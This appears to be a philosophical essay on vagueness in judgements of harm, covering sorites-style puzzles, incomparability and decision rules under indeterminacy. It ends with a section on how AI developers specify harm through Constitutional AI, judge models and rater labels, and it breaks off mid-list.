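White (2017) discusses a puzzle by Warren Quinn about a man who wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. The dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to turn it up and take the money. At 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all $10,000,000 to switch the device off.

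Each step seems to benefit him, yet the thousand steps together make him much worse off. Let *w*(*n*) be how well off he is at setting *n* with the money he has received. Then:

*w*(1000) − *w*(0) = [*w*(1) − *w*(0)] + [*w*(2) − *w*(1)] + … + [*w*(1000) − *w*(999)]

He would rather be back at the start, so the left side is negative. At least one of the thousand differences on the right must therefore be negative too. If numbers can represent his well-being, at least one step leaves him worse off despite the extra $10,000.

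One can resist this by denying that numbers can represent his well-being. Perhaps each setting is better for him than the one before, while the last is worse than the first. "Better than" is then not *transitive*, meaning that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. That is a lot to accept in order to keep the claim that he loses nothing when he feels no difference, and there is some reason to doubt that claim. He can tell setting 1,000 from setting 0, so there is a first setting that he can tell from 0. Suppose it is 40. Then he can tell 40 from 0 but not 39 from 0, even though he notices nothing when he moves from 39 to 40. "Can tell apart" may be vague, but however we make it precise, some neighbouring settings differ in this way.

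The sum also does not show which step is harmful. At low settings the money may be worth more than the added pain, and at high settings less, so he would do best to stop somewhere in between, though it may be indeterminate where. If so, it is determinate that he eventually goes too far, but there may be no particular turn that is determinately the first mistake.

### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's example spreads the steps over many people. The New Statesman retells it with a dial that runs from one to 1,000. In the old days, each of a thousand torturers turned up one victim's dial until that victim was in agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up all thousand victims' dials by one setting. No victim feels the difference one press makes, but by the end of the day all of them are in agony, just as before.

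Parfit rejects as a mistake the principle, quoted in Shrader-Frechette (1987), that an act cannot be right or wrong because of its effects if those effects are imperceptible. He offers two explanations of why the torturers still act wrongly. The first is that pain can become worse without the victim noticing. Each torturer then adds one small step of pain for each of a thousand victims, which comes to as much suffering as the thousand steps he used to inflict on one. The second is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause perceptible harm. Similarly, if a thousand people each add a pint of water to a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert, each pint gives each man only a drop or so, but all the pints together give each man a pint.

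The sum that applied to the self-torturer shows that some step between the first setting and the last makes each victim worse off, but it helps less here. If every other torturer is going to press his button, the dials will reach 999 without any given torturer and 1,000 with him. Each torturer therefore makes the same difference, that between *w*(999) and *w*(1000). If that step makes no difference to the victims, the comparative account implies that no torturer harms anyone, even though together they harm every victim.

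Shelly Kagan replies that small contributions must trigger a noticeable harm at some point. Suppose a victim's pain increases by 50 units, but only after every 50th press. A torturer who has no idea how many others will press has about a 1 in 50 chance of triggering the increase, so his expected contribution to that victim's pain is about 1 unit. Shrader-Frechette similarly prefers probabilistic risk assessment to Parfit's approach. Julia Nefsky objects that in a sorites-like case, perhaps no press triggers anything. If numbers can represent levels of pain, at least one press must trigger something. But Kagan's reply relies on the torturer's uncertainty. A torturer who knows that all the others will press, and that the last press triggers nothing, has no chance of making a difference.

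Parfit's second explanation does not have this problem, because it does not require any single press to harm anyone. But anyone who accepts it must also accept that acts can be wrong because of harm that none of them does on its own. Vagueness adds a further possibility. If it is unsettled whether the pain from 1,000 presses is worse than the pain from 999, then it is indeterminate whether any torturer harms anyone, although the thousand torturers together determinately harm every victim.

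### Thresholds and the first life in a series

In Schoenfield's amputation case, saving one life is too little to justify taking an innocent person's arm, and saving a billion is enough. Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander object that any particular threshold between the two would be arbitrary. They may mean that one extra life could not matter so much. If so, the objection applies to every vague moral word. Darryl's critics cannot say why one more second should matter so much either, yet nobody concludes that he may look away for five minutes. But they may also mean that nothing explains why the threshold is in the thousands and not in the millions. Vagueness does not answer this second objection, because the rough location of a blurred threshold needs explaining as much as the location of a sharp one.

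Norcross avoids thresholds altogether by holding that acts are only better or worse than one another, never simply right or wrong. He nevertheless relies on a sharp change in an argument against Larry Temkin, who denies that "better than" is transitive. Temkin describes a series of lives from A to Y. We can imagine that A contains two years of torture, and that each later life contains slightly milder pain that lasts much longer, until Y contains only a minor irritation that lasts for ages. Each life is better than the next, according to Temkin, yet A is worse than Y. We can fill in Norcross's reply as follows:

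1. Some property, such as containing agony, explains why A is worse than Y. A has it and Y lacks it.
2. Some life in the series is the first to lack this property. Call it L, and call the life just before it K.
3. The property that makes A worse than Y also makes K worse than L.
4. But Temkin says that K is better than L, because L's pain is almost as bad and lasts much longer.

Schoenfield says that if moral vagueness is ontic, it is not clear that there will be a first life of this kind. On the Barnes–Williams model of ontic vagueness, however, there is one, just as there is a last permissible second, because each candidate world divides the series somewhere. Line 2 is therefore determinately true. If lines 1 and 3 are also determinately true, then in each candidate world one of Temkin's claims about neighbouring lives is false. It is then determinate that his claims are not all true, although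 no particular claim need be determinately false, so Norcross does not have to say which pair is the exception.

Temkin could reject line 2 by giving up classical logic. On the standard rules for degrees of truth, "some life is the first" may be only half true, and intuitionists would not infer it. But a semantic theorist can adopt either of these logics, and an ontic theorist can keep classical logic, so whether there is a first life depends on the logic of vagueness rather than on its source. Temkin's better reply is to reject line 3. He could say that agony makes A worse than Y only because Y's pain is so mild, and that agony need not have the same effect when the two pains are almost equally intense.

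### Harms of different kinds

Suppose that one person loses the hearing in one ear and another loses some of the strength in one hand. Neither injury seems worse than the other. It doesn't follow that they are equally bad, according to what philosophers call the *small-improvement argument*:

1. The hearing loss is not worse than the hand injury, and the hand injury is not worse than the hearing loss.
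2. If they were equally bad, a slightly milder hearing loss would be less bad than the hand injury.
3. A slightly milder hearing loss is not less bad than the hand injury.
4. The two injuries are therefore not equally bad.

Dougherty makes a similar observation about two artists, Clare and Dana. If it is vague which of them is better, giving Clare a little more creativity would not make her definitely better.

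One explanation is that either one injury is worse or they are exactly equal, but we can't tell which. Another is *incomparability*, meaning that neither injury is worse and they aren't equal either. A third is that "worse" is vague. To see how vagueness could produce this pattern, suppose that the hearing loss reduces social life by 6 units and work by 2, while the hand injury reduces social life by 2 units and work by 6. A slightly milder hearing loss reduces social life by 5.9 units instead of 6. The weights for social life and work add up to 1, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are all admissible weights for social life.

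| Weight of social life | Hearing loss | Milder hearing loss | Hand injury | Comparison of the original injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.60 | 3.56 | 4.40 | hand injury worse |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.95 | 4.00 | equally bad |
| 0.6 | 4.40 | 4.34 | 3.60 | hearing loss worse |

Neither injury is worse on every weighting, nor are they equally bad on every weighting, so none of these three relations determinately holds. A slightly milder hearing loss would break the tie in the middle row but would still be worse than the hand injury in the last row. The premises of the small-improvement argument therefore seem right if we read "is not" as "is not determinately". But the argument does not show that all three relations fail to hold, because on each weighting either one injury is worse or the two are equally bad.

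### Parity and the chaining argument

Ruth Chang argues that there is a fourth way for two things to compare. If they are *on a par*, neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are still comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out her main argument, which compares artists by their creativity:

1. Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative.
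2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an awful sculptor, because he is much more creative.
3. A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, leads from Talentlessi to a sculptor as good as Michelangelo.
4. One such improvement cannot make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if he was comparable before.
5. Mozart is therefore comparable with Michelangelo.
6. By line 1, none of the three familiar relations holds between them, so a fourth one must.

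Elson thinks this argument looks like a sorites. Line 4 resembles the claim that one more pound cannot make someone rich, which seems true at every step, but repeating it leads to the conclusion that millionaires are not rich. Chang anticipates this worry and says that if her argument relied on vagueness, Mozart and Michelangelo would be a borderline case of "more creative", "less creative" or "equally creative". She gives separate reasons for denying that they are.

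Elson answers that even if Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, the zone of sculptors who are incomparable with Mozart may still have blurred edges. Line 4 would then be tempting for the same reason as the claim about the pound. If the edges are sharp instead, the argument is not a sorites, but anyone who believes in sharp edges denies line 4, so Chang needs a separate argument for it, and the chain of sculptors doesn't support her argument in either case.

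Elson allows that parity may still exist. He also admits he has not proved that the argument is a sorites. We know something has gone wrong in the argument about the pound because its conclusion is obviously false, but it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

### Broome's collapsing argument

Elson's alternative, a zone of incomparability with blurred edges, is what John Broome tried to rule out in 1997. Broome's argument depends on a *collapsing principle*. Applied to harms, it says that if it is false that *y* is worse than *x*, and not false that *x* is worse than *y*, then *x* is worse than *y*. The idea is that if *x* has some claim to be the worse of the two and *y* has none, *x* must be worse. Now take a series of hearing losses that runs from a severe one, which is clearly worse than the hand injury, to a trivial one, which is clearly less bad:

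1. Suppose that there is a middle zone of hearing losses that are incomparable with the hand injury. For each of these, it is false that it is worse than the hand injury and false that the hand injury is worse than it.
2. Suppose also that the zone has a blurred edge on the severe side. Some hearing loss *x* is then on the border between being worse than the hand injury and being incomparable with it.
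3. It is false that the hand injury is worse than *x*, because this is false on both sides of the border.
4. It is not false that *x* is worse than the hand injury, because *x* is a borderline case.
5. By the collapsing principle, *x* is worse than the hand injury. It is then not a borderline case, which contradicts line 2.
6. A zone of incomparability would therefore need sharp edges.
7. It is incredible that one tiny difference in hearing should mark such an edge, so there is no zone of incomparability. In the middle of the series, it is vague which injury is worse.

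The collapsing principle is doubtful. Suppose two burns are identical except that one also leaves a faint tingling that is a borderline case of an unpleasant feeling. That burn is worse if the tingling is unpleasant, and the two are equally bad if it is not. So it is false that the burn without the tingling is worse, but not false that the burn with it is worse. The principle therefore implies that the burn with the tingling is worse, yet this seems unsettled. Elson defends a version of Broome's conclusion, that incomparable options are borderline cases of "better", but he too thinks that Broome's argument for it fails. Without the principle, a zone of incomparability can have vague boundaries.

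### Why incomparability is not vagueness

If it is vague which of two injuries is worse, then on accounts like the one in the table, it is determinate that the first is worse, the second is worse, or they are equally bad, but indeterminate which. If the injuries are incomparable, it is determinate that none of these holds. Vagueness and incomparability therefore can't both hold of the same pair, but they can both occur in a series, if some hearing losses are incomparable with the hand injury and it is vague where those losses begin. Vagueness about which injury is worse could be semantic, epistemic or ontic, whereas incomparability doesn't require any vagueness.

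The difference between incomparability and vagueness affects the comparative account of harm. Suppose a girl leaves school to train as a dancer, and her life turns out very different from the one she would otherwise have had. If the two lives are incomparable, leaving school definitely did not harm her, benefit her or leave her equally well off. If it is vague which life is better for her, it is unsettled whether leaving school harmed her. The inequality cannot represent either result if we give each life a single number, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

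## Choosing when there is no fact about which option is harmful

Suppose again that an operation would end a cook's migraines but dull her sense of smell, and that there is no fact about whether it would harm her overall. Her surgeon can stop asking whether the operation is a harm, but still has to decide whether to operate. If the surgeon leaves the decision to the cook, the cook faces the same problem.

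### Why the practical question stays open

In *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*, Sud asks why these two questions behave differently. Once we have counted Harry's hairs and judged him a borderline case of "bald", it would be confused to go on wondering whether he is bald. In Sud's terms, judging that Harry is a borderline case *closes* the question. Our inability to find out the answer doesn't fully explain this, because we can still be curious about the seventeenth significant digit of the temperature at the hottest point inside the sun, which nobody can learn.

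Questions about what to do are different. Regina is on her way to a party she promised to attend when a stranger asks for help. If the stranger's need is trivial, she should keep her promise, and if it is serious, she should help. If the need is somewhere in between, it makes sense for her to ponder what to do, and to wonder long afterwards whether she did the right thing.

Sud suggests two reasons why Regina cannot close her question. First, refusing to consider what she ought to do amounts to deciding to act on a whim. A rational person does that only if she has decided that a whim is good enough, and Regina has not. Second, no other question would serve her purpose. We can ask how many hairs Harry has instead of whether he is bald, and Regina can ask how many migraines the operation would prevent and how much the cook would still be able to smell. But if an adviser tells her that she ought₁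 to operate and ought₂ not to, using two precise versions of "ought", she still doesn't know what to do.

Sud's argument about baldness assumes that the world itself is not vague, so that a precise description leaves nothing out. An ontic theorist about harm would reject this assumption, because she thinks a precise description of the cook's symptoms leaves out an unsettled fact. She can still accept what Sud says about whims, because it does not depend on that assumption.

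Sud ends by advising philosophers to live with the perplexity. Standard rules, such as "do whatever is best", make it vague what Regina ought to do, and he doubts that special rules for such cases can reveal anything more. This is a good reason not to expect a rule to uncover a hidden right answer, but a rule can still help in other ways, such as by excluding choices that are worse however we resolve the vagueness. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, looks for advice that people can follow when it is indeterminate what they objectively ought to do.

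### Four rules applied to one operation

Suppose the surgeon could also perform a smaller operation, which would prevent fewer migraines and do less damage to the cook's sense of smell. The precisifications are the admissible ways of weighing relief against smell. For simplicity, suppose they form two groups. The full operation is not a harm on the first group, but it is on the second. The table shows how good each option is for the cook.

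| | Full operation is not a harm (weight 0.6) | Full operation is a harm (weight 0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| No operation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller operation | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

One rule permits any option that is best on some precisification. Brian Weatherson calls it *Caprice*, and Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, builds his theory on it. The full operation is best if it is not a harm, and not operating is best if it is, so the surgeon may choose either. Caprice forbids the smaller operation because it is never best, even though it risks much less than the full one. Williams regards this exclusion of compromise options as one of the most characteristic features of his theory.

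Williams adds that the surgeon should choose at random between the permitted options, with chances that match the weights, so she would perform the full operation with a chance of 0.6. He distinguishes this from handing the decision to a random device. In his view, the randomness is in how the surgeon chooses, and she still chooses either to operate or not to operate. A device that selected the full operation with a chance of 0.6 would be worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 if the operation is not a harm, which is less than the 4 from operating. If the operation is a harm, the device would be worth 0.6 × (−6) = −3.6, which is less than the 0 from not operating. Using the device is therefore another compromise that Caprice forbids.

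A stricter rule permits an option only if it is best on every precisification. None of the surgeon's three options is, so the rule forbids them all. Williams objects to such rules because nobody can follow advice to take none of the available options.

The strict rule does better when some option is best on every precisification. In one of Williams's examples, you have promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. The spoon keeps your promise on every precisification, so the strict rule requires you to bring it. Caprice also permits the fork, because the fork is as good as the spoon on any precisification on which it is blue, and this seems too lenient. A natural repair is to follow the strict rule when it permits an option and Caprice only when it permits none. Williams instead says that both choices are permissible, but that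 a moral person would bring the spoon because it is the only reliable way to keep the promise.

Of these rules, only averaging selects the smaller operation. If harm has weight *w*, the averages are 4 − 10*w* for the full operation, 0 for no operation and 1.5 − 2.5*w* for the smaller one. The smaller operation has the highest average for any *w* between 1/3 and 0.6, so the weights need not be exact. The full operation does best below that range, and no operation does best above it.

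Some degree theorists would use the weights differently and choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. If only the best option is permissible, the full operation is permissible to degree 0.6, no operation to degree 0.4 and the smaller operation to degree 0, so this rule recommends the full operation. Williams considers it the most promising of the rules based on nonclassical logic, but he notes that a similar rule fails for ordinary uncertainty. In a well-known counterexample, a doctor has three drugs. One will certainly relieve the patient's condition. Of the other two, one will cure him completely and one will kill him, but she can't tell which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though it is certainly not the best one. If degrees of truth work at all like probabilities, the surgeon should choose the smaller operation for the same reason.

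Under the remaining rule, the surgeon settles on one precisification and keeps to it. Williams calls this *mind-making*. If she operates, she also judges that operations like this are not harmful and resolves to act on that judgement in future. She has no more grounds for this judgement than for the opposite one. Williams defends her by pointing out that nobody can criticize her choice as wrong while staying neutral on whether the operation is a harm. A critic who calls the operation a harm also makes a groundless judgement.

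Mind-making may still leave the surgeon uneasy. Ruth Chang points out that someone who had to sort people into "bald" and "not bald" would happily toss a coin over a borderline case, but would not be comfortable settling a moral question that way. Williams attributes the surgeon's unease to her unreliable method. By her own later judgement she did the right thing, but she could just as easily have done what she now considers wrong. An unreliable coffee machine may likewise make a good cup of coffee. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams applies the same theory to choices between conflicting values, which Chang thinks are not cases of vagueness.

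### What information is worth

Under ordinary uncertainty, the surgeon could have a reason to order a test. Suppose there is a fact about whether the full operation would harm the cook, and the probability that it would is 0.4. Knowing the answer, she would perform the full operation if it would not harm the cook and refrain if it would. This policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4. Without the answer, her best option is the smaller operation, which is worth 0.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, and she should accept any test that provides it if the test's drawbacks amount to less than that.

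If there is no fact to learn, such a test has no value. A surgeon who uses the averages and forgets this might keep ordering scans in the hope of an answer that no scan could give. Williams observes that gathering evidence and hoping that things will turn out one way seem out of place when we know there is no fact of the matter.

She may still benefit from other information, because the operation is a borderline harm only given what she already knows. If she learns that the cook would lose much more of her sense of smell than expected, the operation may turn out to be a clear harm. Knowing whether a case is borderline or merely difficult also helps, because further research is useful only in a difficult case.

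Epistemicists think there is a fact about whether the operation is a harm, so they can say that perfect information would be worth 1.9 to the surgeon. But if no human can obtain that information, even on their view she should not pay for a test. The two views differ about what she should do only if she could ask an all-knowing adviser. An epistemicist would pay for the adviser's answer, but on the Barnes–Williams model the adviser would have no definite answer.

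Waiting can be worthwhile if the matter will become settled later. If it is unsettled whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, a captain deciding whether to sail could gain a lot by waiting a day. The surgeon gains nothing by waiting if the weights for relief and smell will be just as unsettled next year.

### What the weights could mean

For an epistemicist, the 0.4 is a degree of confidence that the operation falls on the harmful side of a hidden line, and averaging is the standard way to choose under that kind of uncertainty. Williams argues that an ontic theorist can say something similar. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron hold that it is indeterminate in the world which future will come about, but that we should still be uncertain about it in the ordinary way. Williams considers their view the best way to treat moral indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty because, unlike Williamson's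 epistemicism, it does not require the reference of moral words to shift easily as their use changes.

Even if the surgeon is uncertain in the ordinary way, she may not be entitled to average. Williams thinks what we should do depends on our uncertainty about facts, such as whether a drug works, but not on uncertainty about what is valuable. If the surgeon is uncertain about how much smell matters, he would say she should do what is best on the correct weighting, though she may not know which option that is. If epistemicism is true, he is inclined to treat indeterminacy in moral principles as factual uncertainty, but he knows of no compelling argument either way.

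The weights could also be degrees of truth, so that "the full operation is a harm" is true to degree 0.4. Or they could measure the share of precisifications on which it is a harm, as in Williams's rule about choosing at random. Both interpretations need a non-arbitrary way to assign the numbers. Suppose relief can count for anything from 50% to 75% of the total weight and smell for the rest, and that the operation is a harm if relief counts for less than 60%. If we spread the precisifications evenly over these percentages, the share on which the operation is a harm is (60 − 50)/(75 − 50) = 0.4.

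We can describe the same range by saying that relief matters between 1 and 3 times as much as smell, and that the operation is a harm if relief matters less than 1.5 times as much. If we spread the precisifications evenly over these ratios, the share on which the operation is a harm is (1.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.25. Someone who averages should then choose the full operation instead of the smaller one. Nothing about the cook has changed, so they need a reason to prefer one description of the range to the other. Choosing at random has the same problem, since the chances depend on the shares. Caprice avoids it because it depends only on whether an option is best on at least one precisification.

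Averaging also has trouble with small improvements. Suppose the smaller operation is unavailable, so the surgeon's two options both have an average of 0. If a new scalpel makes the full operation 0.1 better on every precisification, averaging requires her to operate. But hard choices don't usually work like this. Williams reports Chang's view that someone torn between giving to an arts charity and giving to a homeless charity may choose either, and that one extra penny for the arts would not change that. Caprice likewise permits the surgeon to choose either option even with the new scalpel, because refraining is still best if the operation is a harm.

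### Permitted choices that add up to a loss

Caprice causes problems when one choice follows another. Williams uses an imaginary machine called the Cabinet, invented by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Alpha is about to enter it, and someone called Omega will come out. It will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, much as it was with Bill and Bob. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers to take $100 from him now and pay Omega thousands of dollars later. If Alpha refuses, he will spend the $100 on a party before he enters the Cabinet.

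If he invests, the broker will return with a second offer. Alpha can have half his money back, enough for a mediocre party, if he agrees that nobody will receive the payout. Williams assigns these values to the possible results:

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the first offer | 10 | −90 |
| Invest and refuse the second offer | 100 | −100 |
| Invest and accept the second offer | 5 | −95 |

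Caprice permits Alpha to invest, because that is best if he is Omega. Once he has invested, it also permits him to accept the second offer, because −95 is better than −100 if he is not Omega. But if he does both, he ends up 5 units worse off than if he had rejected the first offer, whether or not he is Omega. If he makes each choice independently at random with even chances, this will happen in a quarter of cases.

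One solution is to apply Caprice to whole sequences of choices. Investing and then accepting the second offer is not best on any precisification, so Alpha must not do both. But he doesn't know which offers he will get, so he would need a plan for every situation that might arise, which no real person can make. Williams therefore proposes that Alpha narrow the precisifications as he makes each choice. Investing was best only on precisifications where he is Omega, so after investing he sets aside the rest. On those that remain, he should refuse the second offer.

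The same procedure explains why people shown a sorites series feel pressure to keep giving the same answer. Suppose 99 borderline colour patches run from reddish to orange, with 100 equally weighted places to draw the line. A person who sees only the 91st patch has a 9/100 chance of calling it red. Someone who has already called the first 90 red has ruled out 90 of the 100 lines, so she has a 9/10 chance of calling the 91st red. Williams admits that this may not match how people behave. After people switch to "not red", they often go back and relabel the last few patches, but in the model their earlier answers are fixed.

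Applying Caprice to sequences also forbids some sequences that don't lead to a certain loss. Suppose the surgeon has two patients exactly like the cook, and the only options are the full operation and no operation. Depending on the precisification, operating on both is worth 8 or −12, and operating on just one is worth 4 or −6. Operating on neither is worth 0. Operating on one is never best, so the rule forbids it. But each alternative is better than operating on one on only one precisification, so nobody can show that operating on one leads to a certain loss. The surgeon may have other reasons to treat similar patients alike, such as fairness.

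Adam Elga found a further problem, which is that Caprice can forbid an option that seems obviously better. Suppose the broker lets Alpha wait five minutes before deciding and pays him a few dollars, worth 1 unit, for doing so. Alpha would keep both options and gain some money, but he knows that he would then choose at random, with even chances. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 he would get by investing now. If he is not Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, which is worse than the −90 he would get by rejecting the offer now. Caprice therefore forbids him to wait.

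Williams thinks that Alpha should wait and that the theory has to change. If Alpha can decide now what he will do in five minutes, "wait and then invest" is worth 101 if he is Omega, and "wait and then reject" is worth −89 if he is not, so each is best on some precisification. But this does not solve versions of the problem in which waiting brings a better offer only if some unlikely event occurs, such as a special vote at the United Nations, because people do not plan for every such event. This is one reason to prefer mind-making, since if Alpha really judges that he is Omega, he has no reason to expect to choose at random later.

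Some philosophers deny that Alpha's past choices can constrain what he should do now. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss argues that no norms of rationality are essentially about how a person's states at different times fit together, and objects to Williams's theory. On such a view, what Alpha should do about the second offer depends only on his state of mind when he receives it. If he has invested but no longer has a view about whether he is Omega, his earlier choice does not by itself make accepting the second offer irrational. A defender of mind-making can reply that Alpha's judgement that he is Omega, if he still holds it, is part of his present state of mind. But this does not explain why he should keep a judgement he never had evidence for.

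### Whether the source should change the rule

Williams says his theory does not depend on whether the indeterminacy comes from the world or from language. Even if it comes from language, defining "harm" more precisely would not make the surgeon's choice easier, because a definition changes only what the word applies to. Williams similarly says that we can change the meaning of "bald" with a decision, but have to do something to Harry's head to change whether he is bald. A new definition would give the surgeon a verdict but no new reason to operate, because it would not change the cook's migraines or her sense of smell.

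The logic of vagueness can make more difference than its source. Suppose a bower bird wants as many blue things as possible, and can create either one blue thing or two that are borderline blue. Williams considers a rule that counts a thing only if it is true that the thing is blue. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the two borderline things count for nothing, so the bird should create the blue one. If borderline claims are both true and false, the borderline things count as two, so the bird should create them. A degree theorist can instead add up the degrees to which things are blue. If each borderline thing is blue to degree 0.6, together they count for 1.2, which is better than one blue thing. If each is blue to degree 0.4, they count for 0.8, which is worse.

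Someone who wants to avoid harm could similarly decide to avoid something only if it is true that it is a harm. On the theory that borderline claims are neither true nor false, a borderline harm would then not count against an option, and what to do may be fully settled. But this strategy is hard to apply when the difficulty lies in weighing different goods, as it does for the cook.

Accepting ontic vagueness does not by itself settle whether to use averaging or mind-making. Barnes and Cameron combine it with ordinary uncertainty, which supports averaging. Williams, who developed the ontic model with Barnes, prefers mind-making. He also warns that different kinds of indeterminacy may call for different attitudes, so a rule that suits personal survival may not suit harm.

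The decision can depend on whether anyone has the authority to settle the question. If it is unsettled whether Ana's logic course qualifies her for the philosophy club, the members can vote on it, and an official deciding whether to admit her may do best to wait for the vote. This is true whether the vagueness lies in the word "member" or in the membership itself. The surgeon has no such vote to wait for, because voting cannot settle whether the cook would be better off without her migraines.

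## How AI systems are given a line between harmful and harmless

A company that trains a chatbot has to decide in advance, rather than case by case, how the chatbot will respond to millions of requests, many of which are borderline cases of "harmful". It does this with a *harm specification*, which consists of the rules, definitions, examples, ratings and thresholds it uses to set what the system treats as harmful. A borderline case can pass through several of these stages, and once it gets a clear answer at one stage, later stages usually have no record that it was unclear.

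Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks a chatbot to write a message telling a classmate, Priya, that she is no longer invited on a weekend trip. The message contains no threats or insults, but it will probably hurt her. The company that runs the chatbot has a rule that responses must not be harmful.

### From a written principle to a verdict

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, a method that trains a language model on a list of written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model that follows instructions answers requests that may be harmful. A copy of the model criticizes each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In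 the second phase, the new model produces pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one that better follows a randomly chosen principle, and the developers use these choices to train the new model further.

The principle does not settle Priya's case. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that "harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things. A developer can remove this ambiguity by writing that emotional harm counts, but whoever applies the principle still has to decide how much hurt is enough. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes this as substantial discretion for the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers. Judges have discretion too, but Constitutional AI has no safeguards comparable to theirs. He and colleagues note that judges can consult records of what the legislature intended,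 have to follow precedent and can be overruled on appeal.

Comparing pairs of answers partly avoids the need to draw a line between harmful and harmless. A judge model can rank a message mocking Priya as more harmful than one that breaks the news kindly, without deciding whether the kind message is harmful. But the chatbot also has to decide whether to write any message, so when one of the two answers is a refusal, the judge has to draw the line.

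### Judges that read the same rule differently

To test how much a verdict depends on the judge, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. They asked five openly available language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

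Entropy measures the disagreement among the five judges. It is −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give verdict *y*. The entropy is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split 4 to 1, and about 0.97 when they split 3 to 2.

They also told the judges to read each rule either narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose, and picked out the conversations where the two readings led to opposite verdicts. Without such instructions, the judges usually sided with the broad reading. But most of them leaned towards the narrow reading of two rules that mention harm. One prohibits toxicity, racism, sexism and other harms, and the other prohibits harm or offence to non-Western cultural traditions. A developer who gives no instructions therefore gets a line that nobody chose, and how strict it is depends on the rule and the model.

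He and his colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to tell all five judges to use the same strategy, chosen from twelve adapted from legal interpretation. This usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though some strategies failed for some rules. The second was to rewrite rules automatically until one judge model gave nearly the same verdict under all twelve strategies. The rewriting changed "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" to "Your response must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

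Rewriting can also change what a rule requires. One rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version only requires it not to "promote or condone" them. A response that never mentions torture arguably breaks the old rule but follows the new one, although most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule's author intended.

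Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this research treats disagreement as noise. They think disagreement often shows that a rule has several reasonable readings, and that unanimity among judges would be more worrying because it would hide this. They are right that agreement between models is weak evidence of a clear case, since models with similar training may resolve an unclear case in the same way. But a developer still needs a rule, and a written reading is easier to challenge than one left implicit in a judge model's verdicts.

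Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe nine risks of letting a language model settle the meaning of an open term. The risk most relevant to vagueness is the "loss of residuals", where a model forces a borderline case into a definite category, so the case no longer looks borderline. After a new law prohibited library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find them. The Bible is a borderline case, but a "yes" or "no" conceals that. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

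### Ten raters who split six to four

Suppose now that ten people, not a model, judge the message to Priya. Six call it harmful and four call it harmless. The developer can merge their verdicts in several ways:

- A *majority label* records "harmful", exactly as if all ten had agreed.
- A *soft label* records 0.6, the share who said "harmful".
- A filter removes the message from the training data because the raters disagreed too much.

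Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that filters and majority labels are common, but object that these methods teach models to imitate a consensus that does not exist. If a filter removes borderline cases from training, the finished chatbot still receives borderline requests and has to extrapolate from clear cases to handle them.

The choice of label matters because of how training works. Let *q* be the label and *p* the probability of "harmful" that the model predicts. A standard measure of the model's error is

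*L*(*p*) = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of the error *L*(*p*) is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it. Training lowers the error, so it pushes *p* towards *q*. With a soft label of 0.6, the error is 0.98 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.67 at *p* = 0.6, where it is lowest. With a majority label, *q* is 1, so training pushes *p* towards 1. Using all ten verdicts as separate training examples has the same effect as the soft label, because the total error is ten times *L*(*p*) with *q* = 0.6.

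A model's prediction for Priya's message also depends on the labels of similar messages. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would call each of many such messages harmful, and ten new raters judge each one. If a coin toss breaks ties, about 73% of the majority labels will be "harmful", and training will push *p* towards 0.73. With a hundred raters per message, the figure is about 98%. Adding raters therefore makes majority labels a worse guide to how divided people are, although it makes soft labels more accurate.

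Ten raters are too few to measure the division well. If 60% of all potential raters would say "harmful", the chance that exactly six of the ten say so is about 25%, but it is still about 20% if the true share is 50% or 70%.

### What the same 0.6 can mean

Even an accurate 0.6 does not show why the raters disagree. Here are three possible reasons:

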